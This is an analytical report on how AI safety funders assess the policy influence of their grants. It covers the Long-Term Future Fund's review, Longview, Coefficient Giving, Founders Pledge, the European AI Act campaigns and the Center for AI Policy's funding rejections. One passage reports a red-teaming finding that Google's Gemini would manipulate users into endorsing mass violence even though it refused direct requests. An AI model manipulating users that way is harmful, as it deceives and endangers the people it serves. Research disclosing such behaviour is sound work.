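AI safety funders have published little about what their past grants achieved, and most of it concerns research, training and community building, not policy influence. In a 2020 post on AI governance, Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants it had made at least partly for their effect on governance, and roughly guessed what share of each supported such work. For its four grants to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, the guess was below 35 per cent. The post mentions a few publications the grants paid for but doesn't assess what any of the 37 changed. Its author suspected that various pieces of governance work had improved the odds of a good outcome, "presumably by only a very small amount in each case", but chose the examples without regard to who had funded them.

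### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

The most systematic public review covers a much smaller funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) sorted 23 of the fund's grants by how well they turned out. The fund made those grants in November 2018 and April 2019, so the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

| How the grant turned out | Number | Money granted |
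|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | $178,500 |
| Met expectations | 5 | $147,250 |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | $80,000 |
| Failed | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | $287,900 |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest.

The review was deliberately quick. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for traces of each grantee and consulted few other people, partly to see how much an outsider could learn that way. The search found almost nothing about six of the grants, a quarter of the total. Sempere was at first inclined to count these as failures, but followed up on some of them and found work that was unpublished or hard to find. The share of grants at least as successful as expected would be 48 per cent if all six had failed and 74 per cent if all six had succeeded.

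Sempere called the result a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which is lower than the table implies, and found it disappointing. Sempere also thought it might show that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk, since a fund that backs risky projects in the hope of a few large successes should expect many failures. The categories can't show whether the amount of risk was right because they don't record how much good each grant did. For example, a modest project that beat low expectations ranks above an excellent one that met high expectations.

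Six grants did better than expected and six did worse, which is roughly what a funder with accurate expectations would see. However, the expectations are uncertain because Sempere had to infer them from the fund's published reasons for each grant, some of which were opaque. He would not have had to infer them if the fund had published a dated prediction with each grant.

One of the two grants that Sempere discusses publicly was $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, and rated the grant more successful than expected. But the grant's value depends mainly on whether the videos lead people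 to become researchers or donors, or change society more widely, and Sempere had no measure of that. Sempere also didn't estimate how many of the videos Miles would have made without the money.

The other was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre going until 2020, when it became financially independent. This is at least a claim about what would have happened without the grant, but the organiser had the most reason to make it.

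Sempere didn't publish the full review but shared it with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. A public verdict of failure could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and with so little evidence, some of the verdicts were probably wrong. That is a good reason to keep names private, but it also means outsiders can't check the table.

Applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to perform significantly better, which is the most useful observation for future grants. A group with a record of getting draft text into bills would likewise presumably be a safer choice than a newcomer. But Sempere's sample contains mostly research and community projects, and a funder that backed only people with a record would never find new people.

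The Long-Term Future Fund later commissioned some evaluation work of its own. One of its managers wrote that the fund had been unhappy with the results and was looking for a better approach, but didn't explain what had gone wrong. The manager agreed that the fund should publish more retrospective evaluations and named AI governance as one of several areas that needed them.

The same manager wrote briefly that, judging by grantees' progress reports, the fund's more speculative advocacy grants had rarely worked out, and gave this as one reason for no longer being excited about them. The fund had made few such grants, and the most notable ones were private, so this judgment is based on a small sample that outsiders can't examine. Still, it is a rare case of an AI safety funder saying publicly that the results of past advocacy grants had made it less interested in making more.

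### A review of how Longview chooses its grants

For Giving What We Can's 2023 review of Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, Townsend and a colleague had much better access. They saw some private material on every grant the fund had made and nearly the full reasoning for several. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations, as well as Longview's internal guidance and its list of expert advisers. But they had only about ten working days between them, including planning, and Longview withheld some key details as sensitive.

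They mostly assessed the quality of Longview's decisions. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two independent advisers, considered what would happen without its money, and made some funding conditional on the first year's performance. Townsend found no significant gaps in the reasoning, but had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the technical premises. Another file contained only positive comments about the grantee's staff, which Townsend took as a sign of some bias.

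The reviewers could say less about the proposals Longview turned down, because they saw only one that staff had investigated thoroughly and then not funded. An evaluator who reads only the files of successful applicants can't find the good proposals that a funder mistakenly rejected.

Longview acknowledged that other donors would probably have funded many of the fund's grants, so giving to the fund partly freed up those donors' money. The reviewers therefore looked at Longview's grantmaking as a whole and at how well it coordinated with other funders. They found many references to such coordination but didn't check any example in detail.

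Researchers from Founders Pledge and another donor-advice group, Effective Giving, commented on a draft. Townsend wanted to involve experts earlier next time. The review lists no interviews with grantees or with anyone they had tried to influence.

Giving What We Can recommended Longview's fund and decided to split the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between that fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Townsend thought Longview's processes were better but found no justifiable reason to believe that an extra dollar would do more good at one fund than the other. Judging a funder by its skill, much as Teles and Schmitt would judge advocates, can help a donor decide whom to trust, but a funder can reason carefully and still be wrong about what changes policy. Townsend concedes that direct feedback on which efforts had which effects is hard to find in this field.

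Longview Philanthropy is now closing its *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Longview says that running a public fund well takes sustained attention and that it is better suited to advising major donors. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022, and Longview planned to publish a final grant report in 2026.

### How Coefficient Giving words its part in policy changes

Coefficient Giving's chief executive uses its annual letters to tell the public what its money has achieved, though the letters are not evaluations. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that Open New York, a grantee that campaigns for more housing, had "played an important role" in New York City's largest zoning overhaul in over 60 years. In the next year's letter, Coefficient Giving wrote that its grantees had "led the charge" on the same overhaul and on a California housing law.

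"Led the charge" is a stronger claim than "played an important role" because it implies doing more than the other contributors. Neither letter gives evidence to explain the stronger wording. The later letter also states that the two reforms will enable hundreds of thousands of new homes, and a reader could easily credit all of them to the grantees.

Coefficient Giving has a better case that its money mattered. It was the earliest major funder of the movement for more housing, and a few small grants made it the largest. Because there were so few other funders, another donor was less likely to have made the same grants. It is therefore more plausible that the grants helped the movement grow, but how much the movement affected either vote remains unclear.

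The 2026 letter is more careful about claiming credit for a malaria vaccine whose late-stage trials the funder supported. A footnote says that a staff member who co-invented the vaccine as a graduate student deserves much more credit than the funding does. The letter has no similar note about who else was responsible for housing reform.

The letter says that the funder "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security from 2015 by supporting researchers and organisations that went on to do important work, including in governance. It does not claim any AI law as a success. Its main example of this support is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which received its first $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now takes around 100 at a time. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure could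 support a claim about the field's growth, but some of these alumni would have entered the field without the programme.

In the 2025 letter, Berger called progress on AI policy in 2024 "disappointing", citing the Californian governor's veto of an AI safety bill and the lack of meaningful legislation after the US Senate's forums on AI. Berger had not predicted how strongly opponents would organise, and wondered whether safety advocates had made avoidable mistakes that contributed to the backlash. In particular, the original version of the Californian bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents.

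Evaluations of advocacy rarely consider whether advocates made things worse. Berger raises this possibility, but only as a question, and doesn't identify which advocates or grants may have been at fault. An evaluator could investigate it by asking opponents when and why they began to organise, then comparing those dates with the dates of the bill's early drafts.

The same letter shows how a retrospective judgement can mislead a funder. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, spent only about $50 million on technical safety research in 2024, partly because it was disappointed with the results of its earlier grants. Berger came to think it had spent too slowly, because more capable AI models had made the research more productive. The earlier grants may well have achieved little, but by 2024 their results were a poor guide to what new grants would achieve.

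Coefficient Giving has since sped up its grantmaking. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it has shortened its investigations and that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. The post describes no new effort to review grants afterwards. Quick decisions may be right if powerful AI could arrive within a few years, but a funder that checks less before paying has more to learn from reviewing its grants later. The obstacle is staff time, which Coefficient Giving describes as the main limit on its impact.

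### Claims of influence from Longview and Founders Pledge

Longview Philanthropy's reports describe what its grantees worked on and, briefly, what came of it. Its summary of 2023 grants gives each one a single line and refers readers to a fuller report. The line for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which received $100,000, is "Shaped the Biological Weapons Convention". The treaty opened for signature in 1972, long before the grant, and the line doesn't identify which later decision changed. An evaluator using outcome harvesting would ask who did what and when.

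For 2025, Longview Philanthropy reported that its public fund had made six grants and that the policy grantees had "worked to shape frontier AI governance" in the United States and Europe. The quoted phrase describes the grantees' efforts, not their results.

The public fund was also a small part of the work of Longview, which directed over $50 million in 2025. Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to donors, which allows it to support confidential projects. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes one of these funds, which backed 18 organisations in its first nine months, some of them for advocacy. Longview offers the fund's report to people considering a gift of over $100,000. The private reports may contain much better evidence of policy influence than anything Longview has published.

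Founders Pledge makes broader claims in *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, which covers 2025. It says that its grants restarted critical conversations between the United States, China and Russia, and that AI journalism it funded shaped how people across the political spectrum understand catastrophic risks. The page shows no method behind either claim. A new diplomatic dialogue is fairly easy to verify, but verifying a change in how people across the political spectrum understand a subject would require something like repeated interviews or surveys.

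Some of its later claims are specific enough to test. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains five grants totalling just over $1 million. FAR.AI, a research organisation that received $500,000, had previously found that Google's Gemini model would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by over 50 percentage points.

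This could be the start of a good outcome statement, since it names who changed, what they changed and by how much. The order of events also fits the claim. To substantiate it, an evaluator would ask Google's safety staff what prompted the new tests and whether they had planned them before the disclosure. The post cites no such check. It also presents the change as a reason to fund FAR.AI's next project, so even if the claim is true, it is evidence about the grantee's ability, not about what the new grant achieved.

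### A European rights funder and the EU AI Act

The European AI & Society Fund is a useful comparison because it pays for advocacy and has published what its grantees say they achieved, though it is not an AI safety funder. According to its *Annual report 2025*, it supports groups concerned with digital rights, migration, health and other social causes, and in 2025 it reached 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries.

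The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) draws on written reports from 16 grantees, which staff arranged under the fund's monitoring objectives. One indicator is whether policymakers recognise grantees' expertise and adopt their recommendations. For this indicator, the fund records that all the organisations said they were recognised as experts. This is weak evidence, because almost any group would tell its funder the same thing.

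The report's main claim is that grantees "scored tangible victories" in the European Parliament's position on the AI Act. It lists 12 positions that the Parliament adopted, including a ban on identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other physical features, and limits on emotion recognition and predictive policing.

Grantees wrote their accounts in April 2023, before the Parliament voted, so they couldn't tailor them to the result. But the fund's staff matched those accounts to the Parliament's position after the vote, and the list contains only demands that succeeded. Elsewhere the report acknowledges that grantees failed to get an outright ban on using certain technologies against migrants. It doesn't list everything they asked for, so a reader can't work out how often the Parliament agreed with them.

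The Parliament's position was also only one stage in making the law. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 lets police identify people in real time for some purposes, such as finding missing persons. A funder that stopped evaluating in October 2023 would therefore have overstated the campaigners' success.

Grantees gave most of the credit to their coalition, which avoids counting the same result once for each grantee. European Digital Rights, a network that helped coordinate the coalition, wrote that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements". That is a strong claim for a coordinator to make about what would have happened otherwise, and the fund reports no attempt to test it.

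Some claims have better support. The fund notes that Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the Act, publicly recognised two campaigns' part in the debate over facial recognition. Benifei was in a position to know, though a politician has reasons to be generous to campaigners at a public event.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found technical errors in the European Commission's request for standards under the Act, and the Commission then corrected them. According to the fund, no other organisation had identified these errors. If so, the council probably influenced the correction. An evaluator could strengthen the case by asking Commission staff whether they had already noticed the errors.

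The fund also credits the council with advocating that the Act cover general-purpose AI models. The evidence of the council's influence is much weaker here because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had drawn politicians' attention to such models. An evaluator would have to separate the council's influence from that of the news and of other groups making the same demand.

An earlier summary of grantees' reports, from when the organisation was called the European AI Fund, similarly claimed "tangible impact in changing legislation". The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) focuses on how to support grantees, for example with flexible funding and small grants for rapid joint action. Those lessons may help other funders, but they don't test whether any grantee influenced a decision.

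### Which of the four tools funders have publicly used

| Grants or claims reviewed | Who made the judgement | Whom they consulted | Closest of the four tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2018–2019 | An outside researcher | A few grantees | Outcome harvesting, without substantiation |
| Longview's public fund, 2023 | A group that had helped start the fund | Longview, and other funders' researchers on a draft | Registered predictions, for some grants |
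| Coefficient Giving's letters, 2025–2026 | The funder | No outside witness cited | None |
| Founders Pledge's reports, 2025–2026 | The funder | No outside witness cited | None |
| European AI & Society Fund, 2023 | Grantees and the fund's staff | Grantees | Outcome harvesting, without substantiation |

Registering predictions, as Coefficient Giving and Longview have done, is the only one of the four tools that AI safety funders have clearly adopted. No AI safety funder appears to have published a review that uses outcome harvesting or contribution analysis, and the reviews in the table include no bellwether interviews. These findings are based only on public documents and don't cover the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose practice is still unknown.

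The resemblances in the table are loose. Sempere and the European fund both gathered results afterward, as in outcome harvesting, but neither systematically asked independent people to confirm them. Sempere's review has an advantage over outcome harvesting because it started from a list of grants instead of a list of successes, so its totals include failures and unknowns. A funder could combine the two approaches by harvesting the outcomes of every policy grant from a given year and having outsiders check them.

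Privacy would limit how much of this a funder could publish, because AI policy groups, like the Supreme Court campaign that Patton evaluated, have opponents they may not want to provoke. But a funder need not name grantees to publish its method, the number of grants in each category and the share of claims that outsiders confirmed.

Longview's largest recent public grants for policy work would be good candidates for a fuller review. In 2024 its Emerging Challenges Fund gave $733,000, over half of the fund's total for that year, to six European civil society groups that had been invited to help draft the AI Act's Code of Practice. The Code sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the Act. Longview argued the money met an urgent need and that the groups had to stay independent of any single interest.

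Each group presumably has dated copies of what it proposed, and the Code went through several public drafts. An evaluator could look for proposals that only one group had made, check whether they appeared in the next draft, and ask its drafters where the wording came from. The result would be a contribution claim about particular passages, similar to the one about the definition in L's bill.

Tilli (2025) writes in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, "engaged productively" with the consultation on the Code. The foundation had argued that the Code should cover risks from several AI systems interacting. Its participation was an output, and a general claim to have influenced the Code would be hard to assess because many other organisations also took part. If a later draft included a passage on these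 risks, the evaluator would need to find out who else had asked for it.

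## How AI policy groups are judged when they seek further funding

Funders seldom explain publicly why they refused to fund a policy group. The best-documented case in AI safety is the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025 after several funders turned it down. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published their replies that June. Green-Lowe had wanted the money and disagreed with the decisions, but reproduced the main letters from Open Philanthropy and Longview in full. The five largest AI safety funders also received a draft a week before publication so they could correct errors.

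### What the Center for AI Policy did

CAIP began work in 2023 and lobbied Congress for laws that would greatly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors to evaluate the models and emergency powers for the government. Congress was unlikely to enact this proposal soon, so CAIP also drafted bills on narrower subjects such as cybersecurity and whistleblower protection.

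In two years CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and over 150 staffers came to its eight briefings. It also reported results that depended on other people. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, one of which gave a safety office more power. Three offices quoted its endorsement in press releases about their bills. A congressman it had endorsed wrote to the heads of AI companies in language that echoed its candidate questionnaire.

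Unlike the meetings and briefings, which were outputs, the accepted edits were outcomes, and they are the best evidence that CAIP influenced anything. A former staff member nevertheless concluded that nobody really knows what impact CAIP had, because it was mostly building relationships that it expected to use later. Green-Lowe put the cost at about $2 million. When the money ran short, CAIP asked the main AI safety funders to keep it going.

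### What the funders replied

Open Philanthropy gave the most detailed reasons. It praised CAIP's policy thinking but wrote that the group's counterfactual impact "does not clear our especially high bar" for lobbying organisations. It doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and thought the group's lobbying record was better than it had first believed, but still not strong enough. It added that several advocacy groups were now doing great work and that there were too few donors to support them all.

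The high bar is partly due to tax. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), an American non-profit that can lobby far more than a charity but whose donors get no tax deduction. A donor whose deduction is worth 35 per cent can give a charity $1 million at a cost of $650,000. A lobbying group gets only $650,000 for the same cost, so it has to do about 54 per cent more good per dollar to be as attractive. Most private foundations can't give such groups significant sums. This explains why Open Philanthropy wanted more from a lobbying group than from a think tank, but it never told CAIP how much more.

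Longview named no weakness when it wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that AI policy had more promising opportunities than Longview's donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in March 2024, saying it had too many applications to give feedback. A year later, one of the fund's managers told Green-Lowe that CAIP seemed to be conflating unreliable AI products with AI that might wipe out humanity, and might give up clarity for political influence. Green-Lowe cited three recent articles in which CAIP had stated the larger danger plainly, but the manager did not respond to them directly.

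The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed CAIP before. This time, one of the people who recommend its grants said they were "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Another had received more excellent applications from US policy groups than there was room to fund. Some thought other groups had done more to bring about "counterfactual policy changes" but didn't name any, so CAIP could not dispute the comparison or learn from it.

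According to the former staff member, CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people familiar with the funders said these failings were the main reason CAIP struggled to raise money, more than any general dislike of advocacy.

Green-Lowe suspected that funders had put too much weight on one of those departures. A co-founder had left in 2024 after concluding that political change was harder than expected and that CAIP was too weak to achieve its mission in time. Green-Lowe agreed that CAIP would probably fail, but thought the stakes justified paying for a small chance of success. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Longview mentioned hiring or departures in its letter, so it is unclear how much either affected the funders' decisions.

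### Multiplying a law's value by how close it came

At least one major donor told Green-Lowe that it was trying to measure counterfactual impact. As Green-Lowe understood it, the donor estimated how much good a law would do if it passed, then asked how close the law had come to passing. Green-Lowe couldn't see why this counted against CAIP, since the laws it backed were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do far more good.

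Suppose the donor compares group A's framework law with another group's campaign for a licensing law, and treats closeness as the chance that the bill would pass. The figures are invented:

| | Framework law | Licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Value if passed | 50 | 1,000 |
| Chance of passing with the campaign | 60% | 2% |
| Value × chance of passing | 30 | 20 |
| Chance of passing without the campaign | 50% | 1% |
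| Value × chance the campaign added | 5 | 10 |

Multiplying value by closeness gives the framework law the higher score, but most of that score comes from the 50 per cent chance the law had without the campaign. If the donor counts only what each campaign added, the licensing campaign scores higher. The first calculation measures how promising a bill was, so a group can score well just by joining a campaign that was already going to succeed. Green-Lowe gave only a rough description, so the donor may have corrected for this.

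The correction makes the licensing campaign's lead depend on a single percentage point that nobody can measure. If the bill's chance without the campaign was really 1.9 per cent, the score falls from 10 to 1. The value of 1,000 is just as uncertain, and a donor who thinks licensing would do only a tenth as much good would also score the campaign at 1. Two donors who agree about everything the group did could therefore score it very differently.

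The method also gives no credit for work outside the group's own bill, such as CAIP's edits to other people's bills, or for contacts that later proved useful. It leaves out harm too, such as turning AI safety into a partisan issue, which is one of the main reasons funders are cautious about advocacy.

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested measuring projects in a common unit, the "micro-doom", equal to a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement.

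Green-Lowe replied that a funder should at least be able to estimate the order of magnitude of a grant's value, and that a funder that couldn't might as well support every plausible grant in the most effective category, which Green-Lowe believed was advocacy. But a funder that can't tell whether one advocacy grant is worth ten times another will also have trouble showing that advocacy as a whole is more effective than research.

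### The case for written criteria

Green-Lowe complains more broadly that AI safety funders don't write down how they score applicants. Green-Lowe had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges rated whatever the organisers couldn't count, and everyone could see the final scores.

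Under Green-Lowe's proposal, funders could overrule the total score if they explained why in writing. The main benefit would be that funders had to decide what mattered before becoming attached to an applicant. Outsiders could also see the weights and object to them. For example, Green-Lowe thinks that Ability Central, which funds work for people with disabilities, gives far too many points for having disabled people in a group's leadership and too few for showing that a project is needed.

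If funders had formal criteria, applicants would know what to aim for. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP might well have declined its funding in 2023 if donors had stated what they expected for the money. Open Philanthropy published six considerations for AI governance grants, including the applicant's track record and strategic judgement, but said that it weighed them "holistically". Green-Lowe thought its letter to CAIP addressed at most three of the six and quantified none of them. Many foundations publish scoring sheets, so a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund was wrong to doubt that any "functional fund in the world" had formal criteria. This does not show that scoring sheets lead to better grants.

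Green-Lowe suggested several measures that a scoring sheet for advocacy could include:

| Measure | What CAIP reported | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with politicians or their staff | More than 400 | Whether anyone acted differently afterwards |
| Events that attract policymakers | Eight briefings | Whether the right people came |
| Favourable press mentions | Kinder coverage of AI safety groups, which it believed it had helped bring about | Whether the coverage reached or moved a legislator |
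| Endorsements in congressional press releases | Three offices | Whether the endorsement won the bill any support |
| Edits to bills, weighted by importance | Three draft bills | Whether the bills passed, and whether someone else would have suggested the edits |

Edits to bills are the most useful of these measures because a funder can compare the text before and after, then ask the office where the change came from. But a funder also needs a benchmark to judge the number of edits. Green-Lowe asked how many bills a group should be able to edit for $2 million, and a funder could answer that well only if other groups reported their edits in the same way.

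Policy work is also harder to score than rehousing. A homelessness funder wants to provide apartments, so counting them comes close to measuring success. But a meeting with a legislator's aide is valuable only if it helps influence policy. A scoring sheet would make a funder more consistent, but it could still reward the wrong activity.

Cost is a weak reason for the largest funders not to design and explain criteria. Green-Lowe estimated that Open Philanthropy gave over $100 million a year to AI governance. If it spent about 12 per cent of that on administration, 5 per cent of the administrative budget would provide $600,000 a year for this work.

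### Whether groups would game the targets

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that explicit targets would invite abuse. If a funder scored groups by how many congressional meetings they held, a group could arrange hundreds of pointless ones with junior staffers who didn't work on AI.

Green-Lowe responded by proposing a score for the quality of meetings, with more factors added until the total roughly matched what the funder wanted. Restaurants know in advance that inspectors will check for clean floors and expired food, but the easiest way to pass is still to clean the floor and throw out the expired food. Green-Lowe also thought that a group seeking $1 million would rarely find it worthwhile to manipulate a five-page scoring sheet, especially if the funder could overrule the result.

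The comparison with restaurants works only for measures that are hard to meet without doing something useful. Getting an important edit into a bill probably qualifies, but holding a meeting does not. Judging whether a meeting was good also brings back the subjectivity that the scoring sheet was supposed to limit, though only on one narrow question and in writing.

Unwritten criteria don't prevent gaming either, because an applicant who doesn't know what a funder values can still benefit from befriending its staff or using their vocabulary. Green-Lowe worried about this in a field where many grantmakers and grantees know each other socially. For a funder worried about gaming, the sensible compromise is to publish the criteria but give little weight to anything a group can produce by itself.

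### The Long-Term Future Fund's single score

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may then add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score is above a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for most of the fund's history and later rose to 2.9.

An application with scores of 3, 3 and 2 averages 2.67, so it would have passed under the old threshold and failed under the new one. A group with those scores could be rejected because money was tighter, even if its work was as good as before. Scores of 5, 5 and −2 give the same average, although one manager thinks the grant would do harm. Such a split seems especially likely for advocacy, where people disagree about whether a campaign will help or backfire, so the fund would learn more by looking at the spread of scores as well as the average.

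Green-Lowe objected that a single number merely records an overall impression. If managers were biased towards research, they would score it higher, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the bias. The fund defends having managers with different principles, so it has no common criteria. It has also published sample lists of the grants it would make with different budgets. By Green-Lowe's reading, none of the 20 grants listed was for direct political advocacy. A group like CAIP could probably have learned more about its chances from these lists than from any score.

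### Judging the advocates instead of the campaign

Teles and Schmitt would probably be sceptical of most of these measures, since they want funders to judge a group's political skill over many years instead of the results of one campaign. Open Philanthropy came close to following this advice. It didn't blame CAIP for failing to pass a licensing law, but doubted that CAIP's staff were good at politics. Poor hiring and a divided staff are important evidence by that standard, and a funder who only counted meetings would have missed both. The evidence in CAIP's favour was that it had added narrower bills to its original proposal, and that several congressional offices were willing to be publicly associated with it.

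But CAIP had existed for only about two years, too short a time to build the record that Teles and Schmitt want. A young group has to seek more money long before anyone can tell whether its results came from skill or luck. The funder then relies on impressions, whose quality depends on who is judging.

Green-Lowe examined the public profiles of grantmakers at the five largest funders and counted the equivalent of 19 researchers but only five people with experience of political advocacy. The count is rough, since Green-Lowe treated borderline cases as half an advocate and people with a little experience as 15 per cent of one. The imbalance doesn't prove that the funders were biased, as researchers might favour research for good reasons, but it is a problem for a method that relies on recognising political skill.

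Funders consult people in Washington, though Green-Lowe believed that some of them were new to the city. If several funders ask the same few people about a group, their refusals are little more informative than one refusal. The rejections CAIP received look like strong evidence against it only if the funders reached their views independently.

Teles and Schmitt also advise funders to judge their grants as a portfolio. The former CAIP staff member knew of no other advocacy group still drafting laws as ambitious as CAIP's. If there was none, CAIP's closure left funders without a distinct approach to support, even if every remaining group was better run. In their published replies, the funders compare CAIP with other applicants but don't discuss what would be missing without it.

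### Agreeing on indicators before the money arrives

Lewars (2026), in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, proposes a simpler system than Green-Lowe's scoring sheets. Jack Lewars runs Ultra Philanthropy, the advisory firm behind the climate group's plan with odds on named bills. He accepts that evaluating AI policy work, or determining what a grant achieved, is extremely difficult, but he thinks monitoring whether a group did what it set out to do is routine. Under his proposal, the funder and grantee agree in writing on a handful of indicators, the grantee gives each a probability, and they score the list once a year, including the failures.

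One of Lewars's clients had funded a group that presented its 20 policy recommendations as a success, though policymakers had fully or partly adopted only four. Lewars says four could be an excellent result if one of them was important. He objects that the donor hadn't asked how many were adopted and the grantee hadn't volunteered the number. He would also keep funding difficult work that missed every target, provided both sides had known the odds.

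Good indicators take care to write. Someone in the discussion of Lewars's article recalled an organisation that had helped place a person in government. The organisation reported that this person had drafted a memo for the National Security Council about a decision on AI safety, but about a week before this report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the exact opposite. The indicator "Our candidate writes the memo" would have been met, so a better one would have named the decision.

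Lewars cites a survey by Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin, to show how little donors know. The survey found that 13 of 22 major donors, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies, couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. All 22 were "earning to give", meaning they worked in well-paid jobs partly to donate.

Lewars finds the answers from AI company staff especially worrying because they are closest to the technology, but training a model doesn't show them how a bill changed in committee, so there is no strong reason to expect them to know more. With only 22 donors in the sample, the share among all such donors could be anywhere from about 39 to 77 per cent, even if Future Matters had picked them at random. They were also individual donors, whereas professional grantmakers assessed CAIP.

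Future Matters blames the work's lack of "legibility", meaning that outsiders can't easily see its results. Lewars replies that donors choose this by not asking the right questions. He is right that they could easily ask for a short list of dated predictions. But the donors in the survey didn't know whether the work achieves anything, and Lewars sets that question aside as evaluation. Through monitoring, donors could learn that a group had got its definition into a bill, but they would still have to judge whether the bill would have contained something similar anyway.

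Agreed indicators would have helped CAIP with only some funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it money and could have compared its results with a list of indicators from the year before. Open Philanthropy had not funded it, so they had no earlier grant to agree indicators for. CAIP could have written its own list in 2023, with odds and dates, and shown it to every funder in 2025. That would have been better evidence of political judgement than a count of meetings, because a group that predicts Congress well probably understands it.

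### Why groups can't show everything in public

Policy groups often have better evidence than they can publish. If a group announced that it had written a definition in a legislator's bill, the legislator's opponents could claim that a lobby had drafted the law, and the legislator might stop answering the group's emails. Lewars reports that Future Matters warned about this, and agrees that claiming credit in public can damage a group's most important relationships. CAIP had particular reason to be careful because early press coverage had portrayed groups like it as the naive or corrupt project of billionaires.

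Groups and funders therefore share results privately, mostly with people who can give a lot, as Longview Philanthropy does with the report on its Frontier AI Fund. Smaller donors see much less and tend to follow the large funders. When Green-Lowe argued publicly for funding CAIP, one commenter replied that the funders could see the same case and still weren't paying. This is a reasonable inference for someone with no inside knowledge, but it means that a group can lose its small donations too after a few funders refuse it and give hardly any reasons.

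Funders also have confidential information to protect. A frank rejection might reveal what a congressional office had told them in confidence or how a rival applicant compared. Green-Lowe's decision to publish the letters gave outsiders a rare look at how funders make these decisions, but it was also a reason for funders to write less in future letters.

A group can share some evidence with a funder privately. Group A could show the funder its dated email to L's office alongside the text of the bill, and ask L's adviser to take a call from the funder. A funder that accepts such evidence shouldn't penalize A for staying silent in public, and should be wary of giving much credit for press mentions. A group that gets press coverage by boasting about a bill may make the next one harder to influence.
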